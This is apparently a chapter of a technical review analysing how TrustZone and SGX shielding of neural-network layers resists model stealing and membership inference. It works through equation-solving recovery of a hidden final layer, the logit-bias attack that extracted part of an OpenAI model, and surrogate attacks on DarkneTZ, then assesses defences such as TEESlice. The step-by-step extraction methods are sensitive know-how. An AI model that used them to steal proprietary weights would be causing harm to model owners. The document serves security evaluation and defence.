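| Activation $h$ | Score for fox | Score for wolf | Logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.8808 | 0.1192 | 2 |
| (2, 1) | 0.9526 | 0.0474 | 3 |
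| (1, 3) | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 6 |

With $u$ and $v$ for the two weight differences and $c$ for the bias difference, the equations are

$$u + v + c = 2, \qquad 2u + v + c = 3, \qquad u + 3v + c = 6.$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $u = 1$, and subtracting it from the third gives $v = 2$, so $c = -1$. The attacker can build a layer with weights $(1, 2)$ and bias $-1$ for fox, and zeros for wolf. For a new photograph with $h = (0.5, 0.5)$, the real layer and the copy both give fox a score of 0.6225, and they agree on every other input.

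The attacker still doesn't know the original weights, and no number of queries could reveal them, because adding the same numbers to the weights of both classes leaves every score unchanged. But the attacker does have a copy that produces exactly the same scores as the original.

AlexNet's final layer receives 256 numbers, so 257 queries determine all 99 × 257 = 25,443 differences. ResNet-50 would take 2,049 queries. The attacker doesn't need photographs, because they can write their own numbers into the buffer that feeds the protected layer. An input of all zeros gives the bias differences, and putting a 1 in each position in turn gives the weight differences. At 0.1 seconds per prediction, the queries for AlexNet would take less than half a minute.

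Tramèr and colleagues called this kind of attack equation-solving. They needed 41 queries on average for classifiers with two classes. They also copied a digit recogniser that they had trained in their own account on Amazon's machine-learning service, which took 650 queries, 70 seconds and 7 cents. The copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. The number of queries depends on the size of the layer, so a final layer that was expensive to train is no harder to copy than a cheap one of the same size.

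In *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021) attacked text classifiers made of a public version of BERT and a private linear layer, using differences between log probabilities as in the equation above. When the provider had left BERT unchanged, 769 queries were enough to copy a two-class layer with 768 inputs. The copy chose the same class as the original on all test inputs. Ordinary sentences worked as queries, so the provider would have had trouble telling the attack from normal use.

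The attack did much worse when the provider had also fine-tuned BERT. The attackers had only the public version, so they could only estimate the activations that reached the private layer. Agreement fell to 83% on the two-class task and 44% on a three-class task. Final-layer shielding removes this obstacle because the phone's owner can run the fine-tuned layers and read the exact activations. The attack then works as well as if the provider had not fine-tuned BERT.

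Rounding the scores gives only limited protection. At two decimal places, the third photograph in the example would give 1.00 for fox and 0.00 for wolf, so the logarithm of their ratio would be undefined. But the attacker can choose photographs with less extreme scores. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places did not affect the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still did far better than attacks that used only the predicted class.

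If the app returns all the scores, which is one of DarkneTZ's output options, an attacker can therefore recover the weights of the layer hidden in TrustZone. If the app returned only the top five scores, each answer would give the attacker four equations instead of 99, and the attack would need at least 6,361 queries for AlexNet.

### The last layer of a commercial language model

Carlini and colleagues had a harder task, because they could see neither the weights of OpenAI's models nor any activations. A language model's last layer turns an activation of $d$ numbers into one number $z_i$ for each token, or piece of text, in its vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than $d$. The attack uses this difference in size:

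1. The attacker sends more than $d$ different prompts and collects the full list of numbers $z$ for each one.
2. They put these lists side by side in a matrix $Q$. It equals $WH$, where $W$ is the last layer and the columns of $H$ are the unknown activations.
3. They count how many columns of $Q$ are independent of each other. This number is $d$, since every column is a combination of the $d$ columns of $W$.
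4. They factor $Q$ with a standard method, singular value decomposition, and obtain $WG$, where $G$ is an unknown $d \times d$ matrix.

OpenAI's interface returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens, not the numbers $z$, but it also let users add a bias $B$ to tokens of their choice. Carlini and colleagues used the bias to lift four tokens at a time into the top five, next to a fixed reference token. Subtracting the log probabilities cancels the denominator of the softmax, as it does for fox and wolf.

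They found that ada's activations have 1,024 numbers and babbage's 2,048, and OpenAI confirmed both. For two versions of GPT-3.5, they recovered only that number, and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost $2,000 for one and $8,000 for the other.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that recovers a model's last layer up to multiplication by an unknown matrix $G$. The paper reports no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers. On a phone with final-layer shielding, the attacker already has those earlier layers, so stealing the last one completes the model. The attacker can also read the activations $H$ that enter the last layer, and can use them to recover its weights without the ambiguity from $G$.

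After Carlini and colleagues disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had proposed several defences, including removing the bias option, preventing its use with log probabilities, adding noise, and limiting the number of queries. A trusted application on a phone could also add noise or count queries, but the phone's owner can refuse an update that adds these defences.

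### When the app returns only the class

Label-only output, which DarkneTZ's released code uses, blocks the equations because the attacker no longer has any scores to divide. The attacker can instead collect $M$ photographs, let the phone classify them, and train a new final layer on the activations:

$$\min_{\tilde W,\, \tilde b}\; -\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log\, \mathrm{softmax}(\tilde W h_m + \tilde b)_{\hat y_m}$$

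Here $h_m$ is the activation for photograph $m$ and $\hat y_m$ is the class the phone returned. This is ordinary training with all the earlier layers fixed. With a small penalty on large weights, the problem has a single best solution, which standard software can find. The photographs don't need to be labeled beforehand, because the classes the phone returns serve as labels.

An attacker who writes directly into the buffer can also search for activations where the answer switches from one class to the other. In the fox and wolf example, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 0.5)$ are two such points. At both of them the scores are equal, so

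$$u + c = 0, \qquad 0.5v + c = 0.$$

The solutions are $(u, v, c) = (1, 2, -1)$ and its positive multiples, such as $(2, 4, -2)$. One label from either side of the line rules out the negative multiples. All the solutions give the right class for every input, but their scores differ. At $h = (0.5, 0.5)$, for example, $(1, 2, -1)$ gives fox 0.62 and $(2, 4, -2)$ gives it 0.73. Labels alone are therefore enough to copy the classifier's decisions but not its exact confidence.

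Tramèr and colleagues measured how many queries it takes to copy a classifier using labels alone. For classifiers with two classes, searching for the decision boundary took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as equation-solving. Another method, which repeatedly queried the inputs on which the current copy was least certain, reached more than 99% agreement with 827 queries. For classifiers with more than two classes, 100 queries per parameter, or 26,000 on average, gave more than 99.9% agreement.

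At that rate, AlexNet's final layer would take 2.57 million queries, or about three days at 0.1 seconds each, and ResNet-50's would take 205 million. This is a rough extrapolation, because the largest classifier that Tramèr and colleagues tested this way had only 650 parameters. It also assumes the thief wants near-perfect agreement with the original model. A copy that is a few points less accurate may be good enough, and Zhang and colleagues later attacked DarkneTZ with far fewer queries.

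Hiding a second layer with weights would make equation-solving harder, because the function $f$ between the two layers makes the equations non-linear, but it might still be possible. Tramèr and colleagues used the scores from 11,125 queries, five per parameter, to copy a small network with 2,225 parameters and one hidden layer of 20 neurons. The copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs.

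Cryptographers are also trying to extract whole networks from labels alone, as in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026). How quickly the required effort grows with network size is still in dispute. That paper cites a work whose title raises the question of whether such extraction is "really polynomial", meaning whether the effort stays manageable as networks grow. An attacker doesn't need these methods against final-layer shielding, because only one linear layer is missing.

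### What a thief still has to do

A defender of DarkneTZ can reply that all these attacks take more work than copying a file. Without shielding, a thief who captures the decrypted model from memory can use it without knowing any machine learning. With the final layer in TrustZone, the same thief gets a network that outputs 256 numbers for each photograph instead of a class. To make it useful, they must find suitable data, send queries and train or calculate a new layer. Zhang and colleagues say the purpose of all such splits is to replace easy, accurate theft with attacks that usually need tens of thousands of queries and produce worse copies.

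This probably stops people who would only copy an app's files. The work left for other thieves depends on what the app returns. If it returns all the scores, a thief needs a few hundred queries for AlexNet and no data. If it returns only the label, the thief needs a collection of relevant inputs. Photographs of foxes and wolves are easy to find, but pictures of a rare skin disease may not be. Even so, the work may cost much less than a year's licence for a commercial model.

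Hiding every layer wouldn't stop copying either, because the app still has to give its user the model's outputs, and an attacker can train a copy on them. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes queries as the primary channel for extracting a model. Wei and colleagues copied a classifier for 101 kinds of objects by training a public ResNet-50 on its scores. The original was 94.5% accurate, and the copy reached 93.1% after 6,400 queries. A fair test of final-layer shielding therefore has to measure how much the exposed layers help an attacker, compared with hiding the whole model.

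Wei and colleagues made a similar comparison for private layers that sit on top of a public network. In one design, the private layers received only the public network's final features, much like the hidden layer in DarkneTZ. In their own design, the private layers received a mixture of about the same number of features from many layers. The attacker trained a copy of each design on the scores it returned. With 200 to 5,000 queries, copies of the first design were 19 to 27 percentage points more accurate than copies of the second. Wei and colleagues suggest that final features make copying easier because the network has already discarded most of what is irrelevant to the classes.

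## An attack that fills in the hidden layers from a public model

Zhang and colleagues measured how much the exposed layers help an attacker under DarkneTZ and four other ways of splitting a network. Their attacker can make only a few queries and sees only the predicted class for each, but can also use the exposed weights and any model that is free to download. The attacker builds a surrogate model from all of these, which serves as the stolen copy, and then uses it for membership inference.

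### Building the surrogate in three phases

The attacker needs to know the network's architecture, meaning the types, sizes and order of its layers. This is easy to learn under DarkneTZ, because the exposed layers are readable and the released code prints the architecture of the rest. The attacker's queries number less than 1% of the training records, which for CIFAR-100 means fewer than 500 photographs, or five per class.

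1. **Initialisation.** The attacker downloads a public model with the same or an equivalent architecture. They overwrite its layers with the victim's exposed weights wherever they have them. The hidden layers keep the public model's weights for now.
2. **Stealing.** They submit their photographs to the app, note the predicted classes, and train the surrogate on these pairs of photograph and class.
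3. **Membership inference.** They run a record through the finished surrogate and feed its confidence scores to a small classifier, which answers "member" or "non-member".

If the network has $N$ layers and the provider hides everything after layer $l$, the surrogate starts from

$$\left(W^1, \dots, W^l, \tilde W^{l+1}, \dots, \tilde W^N\right),$$

where the weights with a tilde come from the public model and the others from the victim. The third phase is the transfer attack of Li and Zhang with a better starting point. Their shadow model learned about the victim only through its answers, whereas this surrogate contains most of the victim from the beginning.

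For DarkneTZ, Zhang and colleagues put the last classification layer in the TEE, so $l = N-1$ and the attacker needs only one layer from the public model. That layer usually doesn't fit, because a public network trained on ImageNet has 1,000 outputs and the victim models here have at most 100, so the attacker presumably initializes the final layer randomly. The public model matters much more against designs that hide earlier layers, and in the whole-model baseline, where it supplies every layer.

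The main results cover three image classifiers, AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16. Zhang and colleagues trained each one on four datasets, making 12 cases: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and UTKFace, a collection of face photographs that they sorted into four racial categories. They made every victim model by taking a public model and training it further on the data that counted as private. They tested two larger networks, ResNet34 and VGG19, in the same way. In all the experiments, they assumed that the TEE keeps its contents secret.

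### How good the stolen copies were

The table averages the individual results over the 12 cases. Stealing accuracy is the share of test photographs that the surrogate classifies correctly. The last column is for a version of the third phase that uses the surrogate's loss and gradients instead of its scores.

| What the TEE hides | Stealing accuracy | Membership accuracy, from scores | Membership accuracy, from gradients |
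|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.2% | 69.6% | 71.1% |
| Final layer (DarkneTZ) | 78.3% | 63.9% | 62.1% |
| Whole model | 24.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Zhang and colleagues summarise their results as multiples of the whole-model baseline. Stealing accuracy averages 3.92 times the baseline with DarkneTZ and 4.28 times with no shielding. For membership inference from scores, the multiples are 1.28 and 1.39. The two pairs are hard to compare because membership accuracy has a baseline of 50% and can at most double, while stealing accuracy has a baseline of 11% and can rise about ninefold.

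A fairer measure is how much of the distance between no protection and full protection the shielded layer covers:

$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{A_{\text{none}} - A_{\text{DarkneTZ}}}{A_{\text{none}} - A_{\text{whole}}}$$

For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, stealing accuracy was 81.63% with nothing hidden, 70.11% with DarkneTZ and 15.41% with the whole model hidden. DarkneTZ therefore lowered accuracy by 11.52 points, 17% of the 66.22-point reduction from hiding the whole model. Membership inference accuracy in the same three cases was 82.75%, 81.10% and 50%, so DarkneTZ achieved only 5% of the full reduction.

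The results were different for AlexNet on CIFAR-10. Stealing accuracy fell from 83.72% to 77.15%, which is 11% of the way to the 24.38% baseline. Membership accuracy fell from 67.25% to 57.67%, which is 56% of the way to its baseline. Based on the averages in the table, hiding the final layer closed about 10% of the gap to the baseline for stealing, 29% for membership inference from scores and 43% for membership inference from gradients.

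DarkneTZ thus defended against membership inference, its original purpose, better than it protected the model. Its stronger result against attacks that use gradients also fits the argument that an attacker needs the final layer to compute them. With a replacement layer, the attacker gets only an approximate loss, and the errors pass back into every gradient.

The attacker needed very few labels to copy the model. ResNet18 passes 512 numbers to its final layer, which has 51,300 parameters when there are 100 classes. With fewer than one label for every 100 of these parameters, the attacker built a copy with 86% of the original's accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues had used 100 queries per parameter to get near-perfect agreement. Few labels were enough here because the exposed layers already group photographs of the same class, such as foxes, and a few labelled examples can identify each group.

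More classes made the attack harder. On CIFAR-100, the copies were 9 to 15 points less accurate than the unshielded networks, but on STL-10, which has only ten classes, the gap was less than 1.5 points. With fewer than five labels per class on CIFAR-100, the attacker probably had too few examples to separate similar classes such as fox and wolf.

An attacker can use even an imperfect copy to develop attacks on the original. Zhang and colleagues made small changes to photographs until the surrogate misclassified them, then fed the altered photographs to the victim model. With DarkneTZ, the victim misclassified at least 95% of them in all 20 combinations of network and dataset. When the TEE hid the whole model, the figure was at most 27.5%. For liveness detection, such attacks could matter more than the lost licence fee.

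### How the copy gives members away

The surrogate learns from a few hundred labels at most, but it can recognise thousands of training records because training fitted the exposed layers to those records. A photograph from the training set tends to produce an activation that lies clearly within its class, so almost any sensible final layer will classify it with high confidence. New photographs more often produce activations that lie between classes.

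Zhang and colleagues measured this effect directly. On CIFAR-100, the unshielded ResNet18 was on average 44.7 percentage points more confident about training photographs than about others. For the surrogate built against DarkneTZ, the difference was 49.3 points. The surrogate's new final layer had restored everything that the attack needed. This confirms for membership inference what the experiments by Maini and colleagues suggested about mislabelled images.

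For AlexNet on CIFAR-100, Mo and colleagues report a precision of 51.1% with an attacker who never replaced the missing layer. Zhang and colleagues report an accuracy of 63.27%, which implies a precision of more than 57% on a balanced test. The two teams trained their networks differently, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but Zhang and colleagues' result is clearly better than guessing.

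### Why 50% is too low a baseline for membership

The membership baseline is 50% because Zhang and colleagues' attack uses a surrogate that starts from a public model and, they argue, can do no better than chance. In three of the eight cases with ResNet34 and VGG19, the baseline differs slightly from 50% (50.08%, 50.01% and 49.91%). This suggests that the researchers did run the attack and that it classified nearly every record the same way.

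That result is for one attack with very few labels. The gap attack, which counts every correctly classified record as a member, still works when the TEE hides everything. Zhang and colleagues list each victim's training and test accuracy, so the gap attack's accuracy is easy to calculate. Nearly all the victims classify 100% of their training records correctly, which makes them easy to attack this way.

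| Network and data | Membership accuracy, nothing hidden | Surrogate attack on DarkneTZ | Gap attack, whole model hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 67.25% | 57.67% | 61.0% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 78.32% | 63.27% | 76.0% |
| AlexNet, STL-10 | 65.12% | 58.49% | 64.0% |
| AlexNet, UTKFace | 62.97% | 55.84% | 58.0% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 70.37% | 65.01% | 57.5% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 82.75% | 81.10% | 69.2% |
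| ResNet18, STL-10 | 76.09% | 65.98% | 61.2% |
| ResNet18, UTKFace | 62.87% | 56.33% | 56.4% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 63.17% | 64.03% | 53.5% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 81.22% | 78.63% | 64.5% |
| VGG16, STL-10 | 66.08% | 68.20% | 55.6% |
| VGG16, UTKFace | 58.73% | 52.79% | 55.3% |

The gap attack averages 61.0%, only three points less than the surrogate attack on DarkneTZ. On AlexNet, it does better than the surrogate attack on all four datasets, so using the exposed layers this way would not have helped an attacker infer membership.

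For ResNet18 and VGG16, however, the surrogate beats the gap attack by 5 to 14 points on the three collections of object photographs. The exposed layers therefore reveal more than the labels do, and shielding the final layer clearly protects less than hiding the whole model. In two cases with VGG16, the attack is even slightly more accurate with the final layer hidden than with nothing hidden.

Once the attacker has the surrogate, they can test any number of records without querying the app again, a practical advantage over the gap attack that the table doesn't show. The gap attack needs a query for every record, so a limit of a few hundred queries would restrict it to a few hundred people. The advantage is small on a phone that the attacker owns, where DarkneTZ sets no query limit.

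### How much of the network has to be hidden

DarkneTZ lets a provider hide more than the final layer, so Zhang and colleagues also looked for how many layers it would have to hide to match the whole-model baseline. They moved layers into the TEE step by step, starting from the output, and repeated both attacks at each step. They counted a setting as sufficient when the attack's accuracy came within a chosen tolerance of the baseline. They measured the computational load on the TEE as the share of the network's multiplications and additions it has to carry out.

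They did the same for three other designs whose hidden part can vary in size: one that hides layers starting from the front, one that hides the largest weights in every layer, and one that hides randomly chosen layers.

| What goes into the TEE | Share of computation needed against membership inference | Share needed against stealing |
|---|---|---|
| Layers from the back (DarkneTZ) | 16.51% | 82.13% |
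| Layers from the front | 68.46% | 94.88% |
| The largest weights | 56.05% | 90.60% |
| Randomly chosen layers | 42.28% | 95.42% |

Hiding layers from the back had the lowest overhead of the four on both counts, so Mo and colleagues were right to start there, at least for these networks. But their method has low overhead only against membership inference. In eight of the 12 cases, protecting against stealing required putting the whole network in the TEE, with no layers left outside.

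Zhang and colleagues report in an appendix that ResNet34 and VGG19 needed somewhat more on average, 27.67% against membership inference and 83.63% against stealing. For these two networks, hiding the largest weights needed less against stealing, 69.56%, so the ranking in the table doesn't hold for every network.

The percentages become more concrete when translated back into layers. AlexNet needed 15.78% against membership inference on all four datasets. Its fifth convolutional layer performs 2.36 million multiplications for each photograph, and all five together perform 14.95 million:

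$$\frac{2.36}{14.95} \approx 15.8\%$$

The setting that matched the baseline therefore hides the final linear layer and one convolutional layer. The convolutional layer's weights, about 590,000 of them, take up 2.25 MiB. Hiding both layers is feasible, since Mo and colleagues fitted two of AlexNet's convolutional layers into the secure memory of their test board, but a one-off prediction would take noticeably longer.

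VGG16 needed a smaller share of its computation in the TEE in the same results, but it would be harder to run. The share was 3.01% for UTKFace (its last convolutional layer), 6.02% for STL-10 (the last two), 9.03% for CIFAR-10 (the last three) and 21.07% for CIFAR-100 (the last four). Each of these layers has 2.36 million weights and takes up 9 MiB, and the test board has 14 MiB for everything in the trusted application, so only the UTKFace setting would fit without compression. Layers near the end of an image classifier work on very small grids, so they do little arithmetic for the number of weights they hold, and a count of operations understates the memory they need in TrustZone.

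The 16.51% figure also depends on the attack. With the last two layers hidden, an attacker can still read the output of AlexNet's fourth convolutional layer. Nasr and colleagues reached 72.9% from that output alone, with an attacker who already knew half the training set.

A provider can't rely on the averages either. Zhang and colleagues found that the necessary share varied widely between networks and datasets, with no predictable pattern. The share needed to protect AlexNet against model stealing was 39.44% on STL-10 and UTKFace but 100% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. To find the right split, a provider would have to attack its own model at every possible setting, and again after retraining it on new data.

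### Training first and dividing afterwards

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to providers choosing which layers to hide only after training. A provider first takes a public model and trains all of it on private data. During training, the gradient of the loss reaches every layer, so the updates to every layer depend on the private records. The weights that the provider later leaves exposed therefore already contain some information from the private data.

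One of their side experiments supports this. They tested eNNclave, which keeps the last layer in the TEE and uses unmodified public weights for all the others. The exposed layers contain nothing private, but accuracy fell by an average of 34%. Much of what the private data contributed must have been in the earlier layers. Their own design, TEESlice, also starts with a fixed public part, but adds small private pieces throughout the network.

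The diagnosis doesn't apply to companies that leave a public network unchanged and train only a new final layer. Against this attack, DarkneTZ would then protect the model as well as hiding all of it, because the surrogate would start from the same weights either way. But the company has to accept the accuracy of a model trained this way.

The diagnosis also explains the stealing results better than the membership results. If every layer held usable information about individual records, hiding a sixth of the computation shouldn't have reduced the attack to guessing. The membership information may be concentrated near the end of the network. Or the earlier layers may hold it too, but the attack can use it only by passing it through a working copy of the later layers, and a few hundred labels may not be enough to rebuild two or more of those. The experiments by Nasr and colleagues, which read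 the earlier layers directly, support the second explanation for AlexNet.

### How far the stealing results can be trusted

Most attackers won't find a public model that matches the victim as closely as in these experiments, where every victim began as a public model. This hardly matters when only the final layers are shielded, because the attacker can copy the architecture from the exposed layers and doesn't need public weights for them. Lacking a matching model would hinder the attacker much more if the TEE held most or all of the network, because they would have to train the hidden layers from scratch.

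The whole-model baseline is a bigger concern, because every comparison depends on it. On STL-10, the baseline copy of ResNet18 was only 21.66% accurate, while random guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. STL-10 contains photographs of everyday things such as ships, cats and trucks, which networks trained on ImageNet already distinguish well. An attacker who kept such a network's weights fixed and trained only a new final layer would probably do much better than 21.66%. If so, the multiple of 3.92 exaggerates how much the exposed weights help. Either way, the copy made against DarkneTZ was 86.03% accurate, only 1.4 points below the unshielded model.

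On UTKFace, the baseline was between 45% and 49% because the dataset has only four categories. DarkneTZ's multiple is therefore below two on all three networks, even though the copies were 86 to 89% accurate. The average of 3.92 combines these cases with others where the multiple is about six.

The query limit also affects the whole-model baseline. Nobody can rebuild a whole network with fewer than 500 labels, but the phone's owner can ask for many more. Wei and colleagues came within 1.4 points of their victim's accuracy after 6,400 queries, using only scores and a public model. Zhang and colleagues also tried up to 30,000 queries, but only to compare TEESlice with the whole-model baseline. As the number of queries grows, hiding the whole network protects less against copying, so the difference between that baseline and DarkneTZ should shrink.

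Some of the figures are slightly inconsistent. With no layers hidden, the thief copies the whole victim model, so the copy should agree with it on every photograph. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, however, Zhang and colleagues report agreement on 95.40% of test photographs, and they give the victim's accuracy as 79.94% in one place and the copy's as 81.63% in another. Perhaps they trained the copy a little further, as they did with the others. Differences of this size are too small to affect the stealing results, but they are as large as the 1.65 points by which DarkneTZ lowered membership accuracy for the same network.

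In the membership experiments, the attacker also had as many records as the victim, from the same source. Zhang and colleagues divided each dataset into four parts, two for the victim and two for the attacker, who used them to train the classifier in the third phase. Someone attacking a hospital's melanoma classifier would rarely have that much data from the same source.

Finally, all the victims were image classifiers with at most 100 classes, and the photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are tiny. With 1,000 classes, an attacker with the same number of labels would have fewer than one per class. The drop between 10 and 100 classes suggests that DarkneTZ would protect better against stealing at 1,000, as long as the attacker's queries remained limited.

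### Later tests of the same split

Sun, Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 while developing TensorShield. They used the HiKey 960, the board on which Mo and colleagues had measured DarkneTZ's speed, but increased its secure memory to 64 MB. They also built their own system on DarkneTZ's code. Their victim models were ResNet18, VGG16, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, each trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. They enlarged the Tiny-ImageNet images to 224 by 224 pixels, so the results don't come only from small images.

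DarkneTZ again fell short of the whole-model baseline. The clearest case is ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, where Sun and colleagues hid the four deepest layers instead of only the last one. Those four layers contain more than 85% of the network's parameters, because ResNet18's largest layers are near the end, but the attacker could still steal too much of the model. Zhang and colleagues had found that the same model and dataset needed the entire network in the TEE. TensorShield matched the baseline by hiding only about 8% of the weights, chosen from all parts of the network, so DarkneTZ's failure can't be due to hiding too few weights.

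Across all their tests, Sun and colleagues report that stealing accuracy was on average 28.54% lower with TensorShield than with DarkneTZ and Serdab, which hides the first layers. For membership inference, the difference was 23.15%. They also found that more complex datasets made models harder to steal but more vulnerable to membership inference. They attribute this to overfitting, in which a network that struggles to learn a general rule memorises more of its examples.

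The result from Sun and colleagues is a useful check because they are a different group at different universities, but they used the same method. Their attacker had the same architecture as the victim, a public model to start from and labels for at most 1% of the training data. They also used the same attack software and accepted 50% as the lower limit for membership inference. Their results make it unlikely that Zhang and colleagues made a simple mistake in the stealing experiments, but the results share the weaknesses of the original baselines. Both groups were also presenting systems of their own, which looked better because DarkneTZ did badly.

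*TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the original study, reports averages over all five networks and 20 cases. Stealing accuracy was 4.27 times the baseline against DarkneTZ and 4.57 times the baseline against an unshielded model. For membership inference, the multiples were 1.28 and 1.37. The extended study covers more networks, but it doesn't provide independent evidence because it comes from the same group and its averages include the 12 original cases with unchanged figures.

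Li and colleagues also describe a stronger attack for when the TEE hides several consecutive layers. An attacker who can see the hidden part's inputs and outputs can use these pairs as extra data to train a replacement. DarkneTZ exposes the full input and at least the label from the output. The surrogate attack submitted ordinary photographs and trained on the answers, without making special use of this access. An attacker who writes chosen numbers into the buffer could learn more about the hidden layers from each query, so the shares of 16.51% and 82.13% are better read as minimum requirements than as safe settings.

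## What has to be shielded when the weights are the aim

DarkneTZ protects the model about as well as shielding all of it does, but only if an average of 82% of the network's computation runs in the TEE. Later designs try to match that protection with less computation in the TEE. Li and colleagues reviewed 17 split designs and found that most of those from before 2021 divide the network at a single point, as DarkneTZ does, while most later ones divide it at several. Some designs change the training so that the exposed layers contain nothing private. Others try to identify and shield the weights whose absence would most degrade a stolen copy. A third group protects every layer, either by disguising the weights that leave the TEE or by running the whole network in isolation.

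### Training the private knowledge into separate pieces

TEESlice, the design by Zhang and colleagues, starts from a public network, the backbone, whose weights never change. The provider adds small private layers called slices. Each slice takes the output of one backbone layer and adds its own result to the output of a later one. In simplified form, the activation after backbone layer $i$ is

$$a^i = L_i(a^{i-1}) + \sum_p \alpha_p^i\, A_p^i(a^p),$$

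where $L_i$ is the public layer, $A_p^i$ is the slice that leads from layer $p$ to layer $i$, and $\alpha_p^i$ is a number that controls how much the slice matters. A slice is 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it leads to. Only the slices and their factors learn from the private data.

The provider then removes as many slices as possible:

1. They connect all pairs of backbone layers that are fewer than three layers apart, and train all the slices and factors together. The loss includes a penalty for complexity, which pushes unneeded factors towards zero.
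2. They delete every slice whose factor is below 0.05 and continue training.
3. Whenever the accuracy is above 99% of an ordinary model's, they delete a few more slices with the smallest factors and retrain. Otherwise they only retrain.

The remaining slices run in the TEE, and the backbone's linear layers run on the graphics processor. If the activations between them were readable, an attacker could collect a slice's inputs and outputs and solve for its weights, as with AlexNet's final layer. TEESlice therefore masks every activation before it leaves the TEE. The TEE rounds the activation $h$ to whole numbers, adds a list of random numbers $r$, and keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime $p$. For a linear layer $g$, it can remove the mask from the result afterwards:

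$$g(h) = g\big((h + r) \bmod p\big) - g(r) \pmod p$$

Suppose a backbone layer has the weights (2, 3), the activation is (5, 4) and $p$ is 101. The true result is 22. With the mask (60, 99), the graphics processor receives (65, 2) and returns 136. The TEE has already calculated $g(r) = 417$, so it computes $136 - 417 = -281$ and adds 101 three times to get 22. The masked values contain no information about the activation, because every masked value is equally likely.

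An attacker might also return false results to see how the slices react. To detect this, the TEE multiplies the returned result by a random list of numbers and compares the answer with one it calculates from the input. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the check takes about 1,000 multiplications, compared with 262,144 for the layer itself.

In the 12 main cases, the slices needed on average 4.95% of the network's computation. A thief's copy was 1.24 times as accurate as the whole-model baseline. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, a copy stolen from TEESlice classified 10.90% of test photographs correctly, compared with 70.11% for a copy stolen from DarkneTZ. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between stealing from TEESlice and stealing from a fully hidden model, with up to 30,000 queries.

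The baseline's weaknesses, described earlier, weaken the case for TEESlice less than the case for other splits, because the weights TEESlice exposes were public before the provider's private training began. A thief who reads them on the phone learns only which backbone the provider chose. As long as the TEE and the masks remain secure, the thief otherwise has only the app's answers. Those answers can still reveal members of the training set, for example through the gap attack.

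The 4.95% figure understates the work. It appears to leave out the backbone's non-linear steps, which also have to run in the TEE. Those steps alone usually make up about 1.5%, yet the reported figure is as low as 0.34% for VGG16. More importantly, each mask can be used only once. Li and colleagues acknowledge that calculating $g(r)$ takes as much arithmetic as the layer itself, so for every prediction either the TEE has to calculate it in advance or the provider has to calculate it and send the result to the device. TEESlice therefore shortens the wait for an answer but doesn't remove most of the work.

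Reusing masks would avoid this, but it would leak information about the activations. If two photographs share a mask, subtracting one masked activation from the other gives the exact difference between the real ones, so an attacker who learns one real activation can work out the other. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) examines this weakness in split language models.

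Zhang and colleagues measured speed on a desktop computer with Intel SGX as the TEE and a separate graphics card. ResNet18 classified about 8 images a second entirely inside the TEE, 47 to 65 with TEESlice, and 289 without protection. The graphics card's calculations took only 3% of TEESlice's running time, and the rest went to slices, non-linear steps and moving data. A phone would probably gain less, because its graphics chip is much weaker. TEESlice also used 32 to 64 MB of secure memory in the extended tests, at least twice what the DarkneTZ board has by default.

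The provider needs a good public backbone and has to train the slices from the start, rather than simply convert an already trained model. The average relative loss of accuracy was 0.34%, excluding AlexNet, which improved because its replacement had a larger backbone. But on CIFAR-100, ResNet18 fell from 79.94% to 76.79% and ResNet34 from 81.00% to 76.53%, both well beyond the 1% loss that the pruning was meant to allow. All these tests used a ResNet18 backbone, so a provider who had paid for a larger network would have lost some of its advantage.

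### Why private layers at the end are not enough

eNNclave also leaves a public network unchanged, but it puts all the private knowledge in the last layer. Zhang and colleagues describe its 34% loss of accuracy as about ten times their own, although 34% is a hundred times 0.34%, so one of the figures may be wrong. Either way, the drop was large.

A private last layer can only recombine the features that the public network computes. If that network computes the same features for two skin diseases, no final layer can separate them. TEESlice's private pieces change the intermediate activations, so the later public layers receive different inputs.

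eNNclave's one private layer is also as easy to copy as DarkneTZ's, because an attacker can calculate its exact inputs.

TEESlice's approach has a cheaper form for transformers, the networks behind language models. Many providers already fine-tune these with LoRA, which leaves each large weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin ones:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 768 rows and columns and the thin matrices have a width of 4, $A$ and $B$ together have 6,144 weights, about 1% of the 589,824 in $W$. Li and colleagues treat these additions as slices. In four transformers that classify images, the slices took on average 0.089% of the computation, with a relative accuracy loss of 0.235%. When they also attacked BART, a small language model, on three tasks, the thief's copy averaged 55.49% accuracy, close to the 56.05% with the whole model shielded and far below the 81.46% without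 shielding.

Transformers also multiply activations by each other, which the masks don't handle well. If $q$ and $k$ are two activations with masks $r_q$ and $r_k$, then

$$(q + r_q)(k + r_k) = qk + q\,r_k + r_q k + r_q r_k.$$

The TEE can calculate only the last term in advance. The two middle terms depend on the user's input, and calculating them takes at least as much work as calculating $qk$ directly. Li and colleagues propose replacing some of these multiplications with a simpler kind of attention that uses only fixed weights, which changes the model further.

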